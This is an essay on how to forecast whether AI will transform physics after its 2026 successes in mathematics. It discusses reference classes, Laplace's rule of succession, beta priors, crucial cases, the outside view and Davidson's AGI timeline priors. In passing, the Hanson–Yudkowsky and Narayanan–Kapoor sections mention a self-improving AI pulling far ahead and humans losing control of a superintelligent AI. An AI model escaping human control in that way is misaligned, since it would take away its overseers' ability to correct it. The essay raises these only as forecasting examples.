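On the classical account, which goes back to Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how we list the cases. The probability that AI transforms physics is 1/2 if the cases are "transformed" and "not transformed", but 1/3 if they are "transformed", "somewhat changed" and "unchanged". On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence we include. The evidence that AI solved Raju's problems supports a different forecast from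 the evidence that physicists do not yet credit AI with a major discovery.

The propensity account treats a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, as a coin-tossing machine tends to produce heads half the time. The forecaster then has to decide whether the set-up includes such things as the present level of spending on AI or the physicists' willingness to use the models. Salmon had already noted that choosing a reference class and specifying a set-up raise exactly parallel difficulties. The subjective account treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief. If we require a reasonable person's beliefs to match the known frequencies, we still have to say which frequencies they should match.

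Some versions of these accounts avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist can allow any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. Someone else can simply declare that physics has its own tendency towards transformation, independent of any description of the set-up. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide what we do. If 3 percent and 97 percent are equally acceptable, a student deciding whether to begin a doctorate in physics learns nothing from either number.

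Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually start with the unconditional probability of A and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). On his view, Smith has no unconditional probability of recovery. Smith has one probability of recovery given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and these don't conflict, just as a train passenger's speed relative to the carriage doesn't conflict with her speed relative to the ground.

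Hájek's proposal deals with what he calls the metaphysical problem, which is which probability is the right one. He concedes that an epistemological problem remains, because we still have to decide which conditional probability to act on. For a forecaster, that is most of the original problem. Many disputes would be clearer if people stated their conditions. Someone who gives physics an 80 percent chance of transformation, given that most of its bottlenecks are calculations, may not disagree with someone who gives it 10 percent, given that most of them are experiments. But the student still has to decide which condition describes physics.

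Subjective Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, have a good reply to him. They can argue that nobody needs to choose between the English table and the consumptive table, because a doctor who knows both tables and much else should condition on all of it at once. This gives each person one probability. The requirement of consistency also limits what people can believe. They can't think physics more likely to be transformed by 2030 than by 2035, and if they said in advance what a certain result would show, they have to change their minds accordingly when it comes in. We can use a theory of probability to check our opinions about physics even though it doesn't supply them, just as we can use arithmetic to check a tax return even though it doesn't supply our income.

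This reply shows that a subjectivist can have a definite probability without picking a class, but not where the number should come from. Everything we know about theoretical physics describes only one field, so there is no frequency to use, and two Bayesians who have read the same papers can arrive at 10 and 80 percent without either being inconsistent. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that, for individual cases in general, treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the difficulty, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

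Experience can supply some of that constraint when there are many predictions. Someone who forecasts rain for a thousand towns will soon learn whether it rains in about 30 percent of the towns to which she gave a 30 percent chance. If her forecasts are too low for towns on the coast, she can then treat those towns separately. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that having many cases makes the problem easier in this sense, although statistical tools alone still can't solve it for a single case. Forecasters of AI's effect on theoretical physics will have only one outcome to check their forecasts against, and people will probably disagree about what that outcome was.

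### Unprecedented events

We can use statistics from earlier cases even when the present case is unique. Next Tuesday's flight from Boston to Chicago has its own date, crew and passengers, but we still use the safety record of earlier flights. People who dislike a comparison often object that AI is unlike any earlier technology, or that physics is unlike any other science. Both claims are true, but uniqueness alone doesn't rule out a comparison. Thorn gives the logical version of this point. Every case belongs to a class that contains only itself, in which the frequency of any outcome must be 0 or 1. If we always used that class instead of larger ones, we could never apply statistics to anything.

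A single past event raises the opposite difficulty, because it fits too many descriptions. The economist William Stanley Jevons discussed a person who sees a shark for the first time, notices a pilot fish with it and wonders whether the next shark will have one too. In response, Venn asked what would count as the same thing happening again, such as whether the pilot fish must swim in front of the shark and at the same distance, and whether the ocean and the season matter. He thought that when something has happened only once, we have no guide at all to the class it belongs to.

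The events of 2026 in mathematics have the same ambiguity. AI solved problems whose answers a computer can check, so the closest repeat might be in software or chip design. But rival companies also spent heavily on the most famous problems they could find, so it might instead be in any field with a famous prize. Physics fits the second description better than the first.

A forecaster therefore needs to tell the differences that matter from those that don't. Salmon's test is whether a property changes the rate of the outcome, and applying it requires a supply of cases. James Fetzer, in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, argues that explanations should be based on causal relevance instead of statistical relevance. Forecasters of AI often have to rely on causal relevance, as Venn already did when he appealed to the Englishman's lungs. Anyone who claims that a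 case is special should be able to name the difference and explain how it would change the outcome. For example, one common claim is that AI's progress might speed up in a way that the telescope's never did, because AI can help to design its successors. That claim could turn out to be wrong, but it gives a reason to doubt the comparison, whereas saying only that "AI is unprecedented" does not.

Physicists receive Nobel Prizes and mathematicians receive Fields Medals, but it is hard to see how that could affect what a model can do. The physicist who wrote in Science 2.0 pointed out a difference that could, which is that only observation settles a question about nature. However good a model's reasoning is, somebody may still have to build a detector and wait for the data. This is a good reason to expect slower change where physicists are waiting for experiments, but not to expect a delay in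 the calculations.

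## How much one case can show about the next

Most people who had met only one Norwegian, and learned that she skis, would think skiing a little more common in Norway than they did before. But a single case is too little evidence to set the base rate at 100 percent and be certain that the next Norwegian skis. About 250 years ago, mathematicians worked out how much to change an estimate after seeing new evidence, and their answer depends heavily on what one believed at the start.

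### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives the probability that the next case will be a success, given s successes in n earlier cases. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau call it the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023).

To apply it to AI, count a field as a success if AI transforms it, and suppose that every field has the same unknown probability p of being a success. Before looking at any field, treat all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a *uniform prior*, a prior being whatever one believes before the evidence comes in. If we knew p, a particular run of s successes and n − s failures would have probability pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the same run followed by one more success would have probability pˢ⁺¹(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Since we don't know p, we average each expression over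 all its possible values and divide the second average by the first:

∫pˢ⁺¹(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫pˢ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s+1)/(n+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The right-hand side follows from the standard result that ∫pᵃ(1−p)ᵇ dp = a!b!/(a+b+1)! for whole numbers a and b, after most of the factors cancel. With one success in one case, the left-hand side is ∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. So if AI has transformed mathematics and we know nothing else, the rule implies a 67 percent chance that it will transform physics.

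One can also derive 2/3 without integrals. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts how the philosopher C. D. Broad derived the same formula in 1918 for balls drawn from an urn that holds a limited number of them, as two Swiss mathematicians had done in 1799. The answer doesn't depend on how many balls the urn holds, so the formula also applies to a finite number of sciences. The simplest case has only two, mathematics and physics. Suppose that AI is equally likely to transform neither field, exactly one, or both, and that if it transforms exactly one, each is equally likely to be the one. Mathematics then changes with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and both fields change with probability 1/3. Given that mathematics has changed, the chance that physics does too is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

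### The assumptions behind two-thirds

The forecast depends heavily on the uniform prior, which gives physics a 50 percent chance before we consider the evidence from mathematics. The achievement of 2026 therefore raises the forecast only to 67 percent. The prior would also give a 50 percent chance to an absurd claim, such as that AI will end physics within months, if we called ourselves ignorant about it. Zabell calls this the rule's Achilles heel. He quotes John Maynard Keynes, who asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. But we aren't ignorant about physics, since we know what physicists do and roughly how long their experiments take.

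The rule also needs *exchangeability*, the assumption that the order and identity of cases carry no information. In the two-field world, it means that "mathematics changes and physics doesn't" is as likely as the reverse. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced the idea in 1924, and it replaced a long argument about whether nature resembles an urn. We can treat cases like balls drawn from an urn to the extent that we judge them exchangeable. Anyone who thought in 2024 that AI would reach mathematics well before physics did not judge the two fields exchangeable, and so could not use the rule.

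Even when fields are exchangeable, we may learn nothing about one from another. Suppose that separate tosses of a fair coin decide whether AI transforms mathematics and whether it transforms physics. The fields are exchangeable, but physics has a 50 percent chance whatever happens to mathematics. Or suppose that AI companies have enough computing power for exactly one of the two and toss a coin to choose. Then success in mathematics means that physics has no chance. As Zabell notes, Venn had objected to the rule with examples in which past successes make future ones less likely. The 2/3 comes from combining exchangeability with the assumption that every possible *number* of transformed fields is equally likely. Two fair coins violate that assumption because they make "exactly one" twice as likely as "both".

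Laplace calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds of the sun rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1, but he immediately added that they were far better for someone who understood what makes it rise. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay, warned that such calculations assume "a previous total ignorance of nature", like that of a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun disappear on the first night. If such a person saw AI transform mathematics, they would be right to put the chance of it transforming physics at 67 percent. Everyone else has to decide how much weight to give their other knowledge, which may raise or lower the figure.

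The rule gives much lower probabilities to sweeping forecasts. If the first n cases are all successes, the probability that all N cases will be is (n+1)/(N+1). With twenty sciences and one success, the chance that AI transforms all of them is 2/21, or just under 10 percent. This low figure counts against the inference Neuroskeptic considers, that an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can surely solve everything else in science.

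But here too the prior is responsible. Treating all twenty-one possible totals as equally likely gives "all twenty" a chance of less than 5 percent to begin with, and one success can only double it. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys pointed out in 1919 that we can avoid this by setting aside some probability for "all" and "none". Someone might well want to, on the ground that a general-purpose model will either work everywhere or stall everywhere. If she gives a quarter of her belief to each extreme and spreads the remaining half evenly over the totals as before, one success takes "all twenty" to 55 percent. (Like the other priors and correlations here, those quarters are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.)

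### Starting from 10 percent

Most people wouldn't start at 50 percent. A more flexible prior is the *beta distribution*, which has two positive parameters, a and b. They act like imaginary earlier cases, a of them successes and b of them failures, so the probability of success in the next case becomes

(a+s)/(a+b+n)

Laplace's rule sets a = b = 1. Huttegger (2016) gives the same formula for any number of possible outcomes and calls it the "generalized rule of succession". The starting probability, before any real case, is μ = a/(a+b).

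Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, both start by giving any field a 10 percent chance of being transformed by AI. Ann's prior has a = 1 and b = 9, as if she had seen ten fields and one success. Ben's has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which is worth one imaginary case. After AI transforms mathematics, Ann's probability for physics rises to 2/11, or 18 percent, and Ben's rises to 1.1/2, or 55 percent. Both updated correctly from the same starting probability on the same evidence, but Ben now thinks that physics will probably change and Ann thinks that it probably won't.

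We can see where they differ by rewriting the formula for one success in one case as

μ + (1−μ)ρ, where ρ = 1/(a+b+1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes in any two fields, so it measures how alike the forecaster takes fields to be. If ρ is 0, the fate of mathematics has no bearing on physics. If ρ is 1, either all fields change or none does. In between, ρ is the share of the remaining distance to certainty that one success covers. Ann's ρ is 1/11, or about 0.09, while Ben's is 0.5 and Laplace's is 1/3. The probability for the second field after a success in the first depends on both numbers:

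| Starting probability | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.09 | ρ = 0.33 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 53% | 65% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 67% | 75% | 100% |

A forecaster who says that physics is obviously next has usually chosen a column towards the right. That may be a sensible choice, but the events in mathematics can't justify it. Before 2026 Ann and Ben both gave mathematics a 10 percent chance of being transformed, so their different views of how alike fields are predicted the result equally well. The transformation, however spectacular, therefore gives an undecided onlooker no reason to prefer either view or to change their opinion of ρ.

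Seeing what happens in a second field would help estimate ρ. Ben gave a 55 percent chance that AI would transform physics next, and Ann gave 18 percent. If it does, the onlooker should favour Ben's view by about three to one. If it doesn't, she should favour Ann's by a little less than two to one. Until then, an estimate of ρ has to come from another source, such as the record of earlier technologies that reached several fields, or an argument about what the fields have in common.

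De Finetti, who made exchangeability central to probability theory in the 1930s, showed that people with very different priors will reach similar estimates once they have seen enough exchangeable cases. After seeing 60 of 100 scientific fields change, Ann would put the chance that the next one changes at 55 percent and Ben at 60 percent. But there may not be 100 scientific fields, and Ann and Ben have seen only one case.

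### Hundreds of theorems, one field

An obvious objection is that there have been hundreds of cases already. Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September, and OpenAI's October release alone was enormous. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts fall into 372 families, where a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs of the same thing. So the fairest count is 372 at most. For once there is also a denominator. According to International Business Times, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. (Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 percent, but that isn't a success rate, because the model may have solved other problems that nobody thought worth a paper.)

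One unreleased model produced all 372 results during one evaluation. OpenAI says that most came from a single fixed procedure that used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper was the response to one prompt given to one agent. If so, the results are very far from independent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT doubts OpenAI's account. He told Scientific American, in remarks that Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* repeats, that people should treat such claims as unverified until outsiders have the model and can replicate the results. If he is right to be suspicious, the results may owe more to human help than OpenAI says.

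Survey statisticians deal with this problem all the time. A pollster who interviews 372 people in one village has learned less about the country than one who interviews 372 people scattered across it, because villagers resemble each other. If n outcomes each have variance σ² and are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of them has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)r. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would pin down the average equally well:

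n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Here r is the correlation between problems within mathematics, not ρ, the correlation between fields. If r is 0.5, the 372 results count as 372/186.5, or about two, independent observations of mathematics. Even 4,000 results would count as about two, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.1, the 372 results count as about ten observations, and if r is 0.01, about 79. All three values of r are illustrative.

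The reasonable value of r depends on the question. If the question is how the same model will do on another problem from the same list, the problems are close to independent trials and the sample is large. If it is how well AI does at mathematics in general, with other models and other lists, r is high because this one model's quality affects all 372 results. Neuroskeptic mentions that other AI agents have since produced serious proofs with no human input, which makes it less likely that the October results were peculiar to OpenAI.

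None of this changes the forecast for physics much, because mathematics is still one field however we count its theorems. Ann's 18 percent and Ben's 55 percent already assume that AI has completely transformed mathematics. Another ten thousand theorems would make that assumption more secure, but they couldn't raise either figure, and we would learn little from them about how much fields differ.

Mathematics could be counted as several cases rather than one. The October summaries cover number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and equations related to fluids, and a specialist in one of these may be unable to read a paper in another. Success across this range is some evidence that AI's ability carries over between neighbouring subjects. But the work in all of them ends in a proof, so it can't show what happens in a field that doesn't rely on proofs.

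### The first field to change

People reason from mathematics because it was the first science in which general-purpose models solved famous open problems. Since the case was selected for coming first, rather than at random, it shows that such a transition can happen but is a poor guide to when other sciences will follow.

The way we choose a case can greatly affect how strong its evidence is. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there are twenty sciences and two equally likely worlds. In the broad world AI has had a 50 percent chance of transforming each science by now, and in the narrow world only a 5 percent chance, independently for each science. If we had named mathematics in advance and then found that AI had transformed it, the evidence would favour the broad world by ten to one, and we should be 91 percent confident in it. But suppose we had planned to discuss whichever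 science changed, and we learn only that at least one has. That was almost certain in the broad world, but it also had a 64 percent chance in the narrow one, so we should be only 61 percent confident in the broad world.

The other nineteen sciences are evidence as well. In the broad world, about ten of them should have changed by now, so if mathematics were the only science that had changed, the narrow world would be far more likely. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because capable models are new and a transformation can take years to show. December 2026 is too early to count it against AI that physicists don't yet credit it with a major discovery, though it would be reasonable to do so in 2036.

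How much selection weakens the inference from mathematics to other fields depends on why mathematics came first. If AI companies just happened to try it first, it is close to a random pick, and Ann and Ben can carry on as before. If they tried many fields with equal effort and succeeded only in mathematics, it is probably the easiest one, and the rest will be slower. The actual reason seems to lie between these, since the companies chose mathematics partly because they could score the answers. OpenAI says it moved to research problems after its models had used up its existing mathematical tests. Success may also be easy to achieve in a field where it is easy to measure.

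Selection also undermines exchangeability. If mathematics went first because its answers were easier to score, then it was always more likely to precede physics than to follow it. This especially weakens forecasts that other fields will follow soon, because the speed of the fastest field is a biased estimate of the speed of the others.

### Crucial cases

Although one case looks like rather weak evidence so far, researchers who specialise in single cases make a good argument that a well-chosen one can be worth more than a large sample. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that we can generalise from one case, depending on which case it is.

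In one of his examples, a clinic for occupational medicine wanted to know whether people who worked with organic solvents suffered brain damage. The clinic could have surveyed a representative sample of workplaces, but it looked for one that followed all the safety regulations on cleanliness and air quality. If workers there had brain damage, workers in more careless places very likely had it too. The clinic would have learned much less from a random workplace.

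The political scientist Harry Eckstein explained in a 1975 essay on "crucial cases" when a single case can be strong evidence for or against a theory. A *least-likely case* is one where the theory seems most likely to fail, so a success there is strong evidence for it. A *most-likely case* is one where the theory seems most likely to succeed, so a success there is only weak evidence for it, while a failure is strong evidence against it. The standard example of a least-likely case is Robert Michels's study of socialist parties before the First World War. Michels believed that a small elite ends up running every organisation, and he found that elites ran even these parties, which were committed to democracy.

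This method uses knowledge that Ann and Ben discarded. They treated fields as exchangeable, so they couldn't single out any field as the one where AI was least likely to succeed. If we can rank the fields from hardest to easiest for AI, and AI succeeds in the hardest, we have good reason to expect success in all the others, even though we have seen only one. But mathematics is the hardest field on one plausible ranking and the easiest on another.

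If the difficulty of the thinking limits AI, mathematics is a least-likely case for AI success. Yates calls it "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", and the Riemann hypothesis was about as difficult as mathematics gets. According to Neuroskeptic, the consensus in September was that proving it would be far harder than solving Navier–Stokes, and only weeks before the proof, experts were discussing whether AI might manage it by 2050. Presumably, few calculations in theoretical physics are too hard for an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

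Mathematics is a most-likely case if what matters is how easily an answer can be checked. Hindustan Times points out that an AI model can safely propose thousands of flawed arguments, because the checking software will reject them. Neuroskeptic adds that the software also helps with the search, since a model can prove small results one at a time, verify each with the software, and use them to build towards the main theorem. He thinks that a vast number of strategies must have failed before the published one worked. A biologist can't work like this, because each wrong idea may take up a year of her time in the laboratory, and even the right one produces noisy data that she can't fully trust.

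Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent belief that AI will soon transform most sciences, and thinks that if this is so, AI had a 90 percent chance of transforming mathematics by now. If AI has transformed mathematics, her new belief should depend on how likely that was if AI will *not* soon transform most sciences. If the obstacle in other sciences is difficulty, success in mathematics was unlikely, say 5 percent, and her belief should rise to 89 percent. If the obstacle is checking results, AI would probably have transformed mathematics anyway, say with 80 percent probability, and her belief should rise to only about 33 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but the choice of obstacle changes her belief much more than counting theorems could.

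The experts' surprise doesn't settle whether the first reading is right. People who expected a proof in 2050 evidently didn't think mathematics was an easy target for AI, but their surprise shows only that they were wrong about something. They may have underestimated how fast AI was improving at everything, or how much a perfect checker helps, and these mistakes have very different implications for biology. It would be more convincing if someone had written down before 2026, with reasons, which kind of case mathematics was. Flyvbjerg admits that no general method will identify a critical case with certainty, and once the result is known, enthusiasts will be tempted to call mathematics a hard case and sceptics to call it an easy one.

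Both readings can also be right about different parts of a scientist's work. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that length and difficulty no longer do much to keep AI from doing a calculation, but it is almost no evidence about experiments. We would need evidence about physics and chemistry themselves to know how much of the work in them is as easy to check as a proof.

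## The outside view in AI forecasting, and its critics

A single case provides little evidence, so forecasters often turn to the records of many others. This works well for projects such as writing textbooks and building railways. AI forecasters took up the method in the 2000s and have argued ever since about whether it can work for something that has happened only once or never.

### Textbooks and tramlines

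In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school curriculum on decision-making with a group of teachers and academics in Israel. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the work would take, and all the answers were between eighteen and thirty months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's group slightly below average. Yet his own estimate, written a few minutes earlier, was much the same as everyone else's. The group carried on and finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost interest.

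Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which contrasts the inside view with the outside view. People who take the inside view plan from the details of their own project and tend to imagine it going roughly as intended. They can't list all the illnesses, quarrels and changes of government that might delay it. The outside view relies on statistics from past projects, which already include such delays.

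Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar who defended single case studies, also turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their cost overruns, and uses it to correct the estimate for the new project. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh, for example, expected it to cost £255 million. Among 46 finished rail projects, half had overrun by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. Adding 40 percent therefore gave a budget of £357 million, with an even chance of being enough, and adding 57 percent gave £400 million, with an 80 percent chance. (Edinburgh eventually built part of this line joined to part of another. It opened in 2014 and cost £776 million, well over its budget.)

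The reference class problem arises even here. A tram that runs along streets is like a road in some ways, and roads overrun less. For an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, Flyvbjerg's uplift for roads was 32 percent, which would have raised the promoters' £255 million to £337 million. But the budgets from the two classes differ by less than a fifth, so a planner who picks the wrong class still gets a better budget than the promoters did.

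The outside view works for railways because dozens have been finished and there is an agreed way to measure an overrun. The causes of overruns also persist, since promoters still want their projects approved and builders still run into unexpected ground conditions. A forecaster of AI's effect on physics has none of these advantages.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how suddenly machine intelligence would change the world. Hanson's reference class was the few times the world economy began to grow much faster, such as after the arrival of farming and of industry. He thought innovators in those transitions had ended up sharing much of the gain with everyone else, and expected AI's gains to spread the same way. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design might pull far ahead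 of everyone else, perhaps within weeks.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for homework and building projects, but argued that old statistics stop being a guide when the process that produced them changes. One of his examples was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers designed those chips. If AIs running on the chips took over the design work, each new generation of chips would make the designers think faster, and we would have no reason to expect the doubling time to stay at two years.

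He called this kind of reasoning the "weak inside view". A strong inside view uses a detailed model to predict when things will happen, and he agreed that such models often do badly. The weak version reasons about causes but draws only rough conclusions, such as that the doubling time would probably shrink.

Hanson replied that clever people can invent a causal story for almost anything. He wanted people to test their concepts on many familiar cases before applying them to an unfamiliar one. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation this way, but nobody had done so with Yudkowsky's idea of self-improving AI. The demand is reasonable, but Hanson's own reference class had only about three members, which Flyvbjerg would probably have considered too few even for forecasting a tram budget.

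In a 2010 post, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. Someone names a reference class, says what it implies, and dismisses every argument about causes as an excuse. But an opponent can do the same with a different class, an exchange known as "reference class tennis". In the dispute about physics, one side can say that AI transformed mathematics, the other can reply that it has not transformed biology, and the exchange can continue indefinitely.

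The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, replies that a reference class should start a conversation. He finds the tennis objection informative but "not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range. We can also see which comparison someone has to rely on to reach an extreme forecast. If a forecaster can get above 60 percent for physics only by comparing it with mathematics, then she and her critics know which comparison to examine, even if they don't settle their disagreement.

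### What people call the outside view

By 2021, people were using "outside view" to mean much more than Flyvbjerg's method. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, listed its uses from memory, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts, adjusting for one's own bias, averaging several methods, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

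Kokotajlo worried that other methods called "the outside view" were getting undeserved credit from the good reputation of forecasting from the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman's evidence concerns those statistics. It doesn't support someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" and means only that it sounds weird. Kokotajlo didn't object to any of the methods, but he wanted people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

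He also separates reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that definition, the argument from mathematics to physics is an analogy. People can still learn from it, but they shouldn't expect it to be as accurate as a forecast based on 46 railways.

One reader, who had found the distinction helpful for years, objected that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and nobody proposes giving up those words. This reader thought that asking "what do you mean by that?" would be enough. Another suggested that the methods on each list do have something in common: people use the outside methods to look for patterns and the inside ones to look for mechanisms. This reader agreed, though, that calling Hanson's growth argument an "outside view" had made it sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo called the moderate proposal sensible but stood by his own.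 Either policy would help with physics, since a student who hears that "the outside view" favours rapid change needs to know whether this means a set of past cases or a trend line.

### Can a forecast have no reference class?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that no usable reference class exists for whether AI will cause human extinction. They arrange forecasts along a spectrum. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's odds. Past accidents are a good guide for a car insurer, whose estimates might vary by 20 percent or so depending on the data. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast, and extinction by AI is much harder still.

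People have proposed several reference classes for human extinction caused by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. By contrast, they argue, astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity even though no one has observed such an impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with their size, so they can extrapolate to large ones.

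Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecast made without a reference class or a theory is a guess. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. It is also hard to find out which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score.

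The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose studies identified superforecasters, is more hopeful about forecasting unusual events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his point that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to reference classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. They accept this for Greece and say that extinction is much further from anything in the record. But they concede that the difference is one of degree, and that we can learn something qualitative from past breakthroughs and catastrophes.

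Officials also have to set policy before a better reference class is available. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were small, even if it has never estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that burdensome restrictions need reasons the public can examine, and that a guess expressed as a percentage isn't such a reason. This seems right as an objection to quoting 3 percent as if it were a measurement, but less convincing as an objection to using rough estimates at all.

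The transformation of a science is also much more ordinary than extinction. Physics has already adopted the telescope, the particle accelerator and the computer, and people will be able to observe how it fares with AI. On the spectrum from coin flips to extinction, such a transformation is probably closer to a Greek exit from the euro, where a reference class can narrow the range of plausible answers but not settle on one.

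### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most thorough attempt to use reference classes in AI forecasting is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person learns how much researchers have put into the field, and that AGI has not yet been built. He asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

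Davidson treats each year as a trial that might produce AGI, with the same unknown chance each time. Laplace's rule of succession, after 64 failures, gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the sixteen years to 2036. But the rule starts with a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which would have given the researchers of 1956 a very optimistic 91 percent chance of producing AGI within ten years.

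He therefore replaces the 50 percent with a much smaller *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If this is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. This is the beta formula that Ann and Ben used, with v in place of a and no real successes. Davidson's central values are N = 300 and v = 1, so 64 failures bring the annual chance down from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is then

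363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or 95.8 percent, which leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The long record of failure has done surprisingly little, lowering the annual chance by less than a fifth. People who dismiss AGI because researchers have been promising it since the 1950s must therefore have thought it very difficult to begin with.

Nearly everything depends on N, and this is where Davidson uses reference classes. He has four:

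| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
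| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, he lists eleven scientific and technical successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his cautious estimate gives AGI only a 25 percent chance in its first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. The second class limits how high the estimate can reasonably go, because if scientists are pursuing ten revolutionary technologies and we give each a high chance, we will expect several revolutions a decade. For the third, he assumes that history contains two transformations comparable to AGI, and reasons that AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind.

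He considers values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, which give between 1.5 and 8.9 percent for 2036. He then tries two other definitions of a trial. If a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total work that researchers have done, his central estimate rises to 8 percent, because the field has been growing quickly and each year therefore contains more trials. If a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, the estimate is 15 percent. Combining all three definitions, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, he gets about 8 percent. More cautious choices give 1 percent, and more aggressive ones give 18 percent.

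### Objections to Davidson's method

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with the same chance of success. Research doesn't fit this description well, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when too much else had to come first. A reader commenting on the guide on the forum LessWrong went further, saying that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability.

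Davidson anticipated much of this. He built versions of the model in which researchers must achieve several things before reaching AGI, and set them to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years. These versions make early success much less likely, but after a few decades their annual chances differ from the simple model's by less than a factor of two. The coin-tossing assumption may therefore do little harm to a forecast made in 2021. The first-trial probability is a bigger worry. A tenfold change in it changes the result about sixfold, and Davidson's evidence for it is fairly weak, as he acknowledges.

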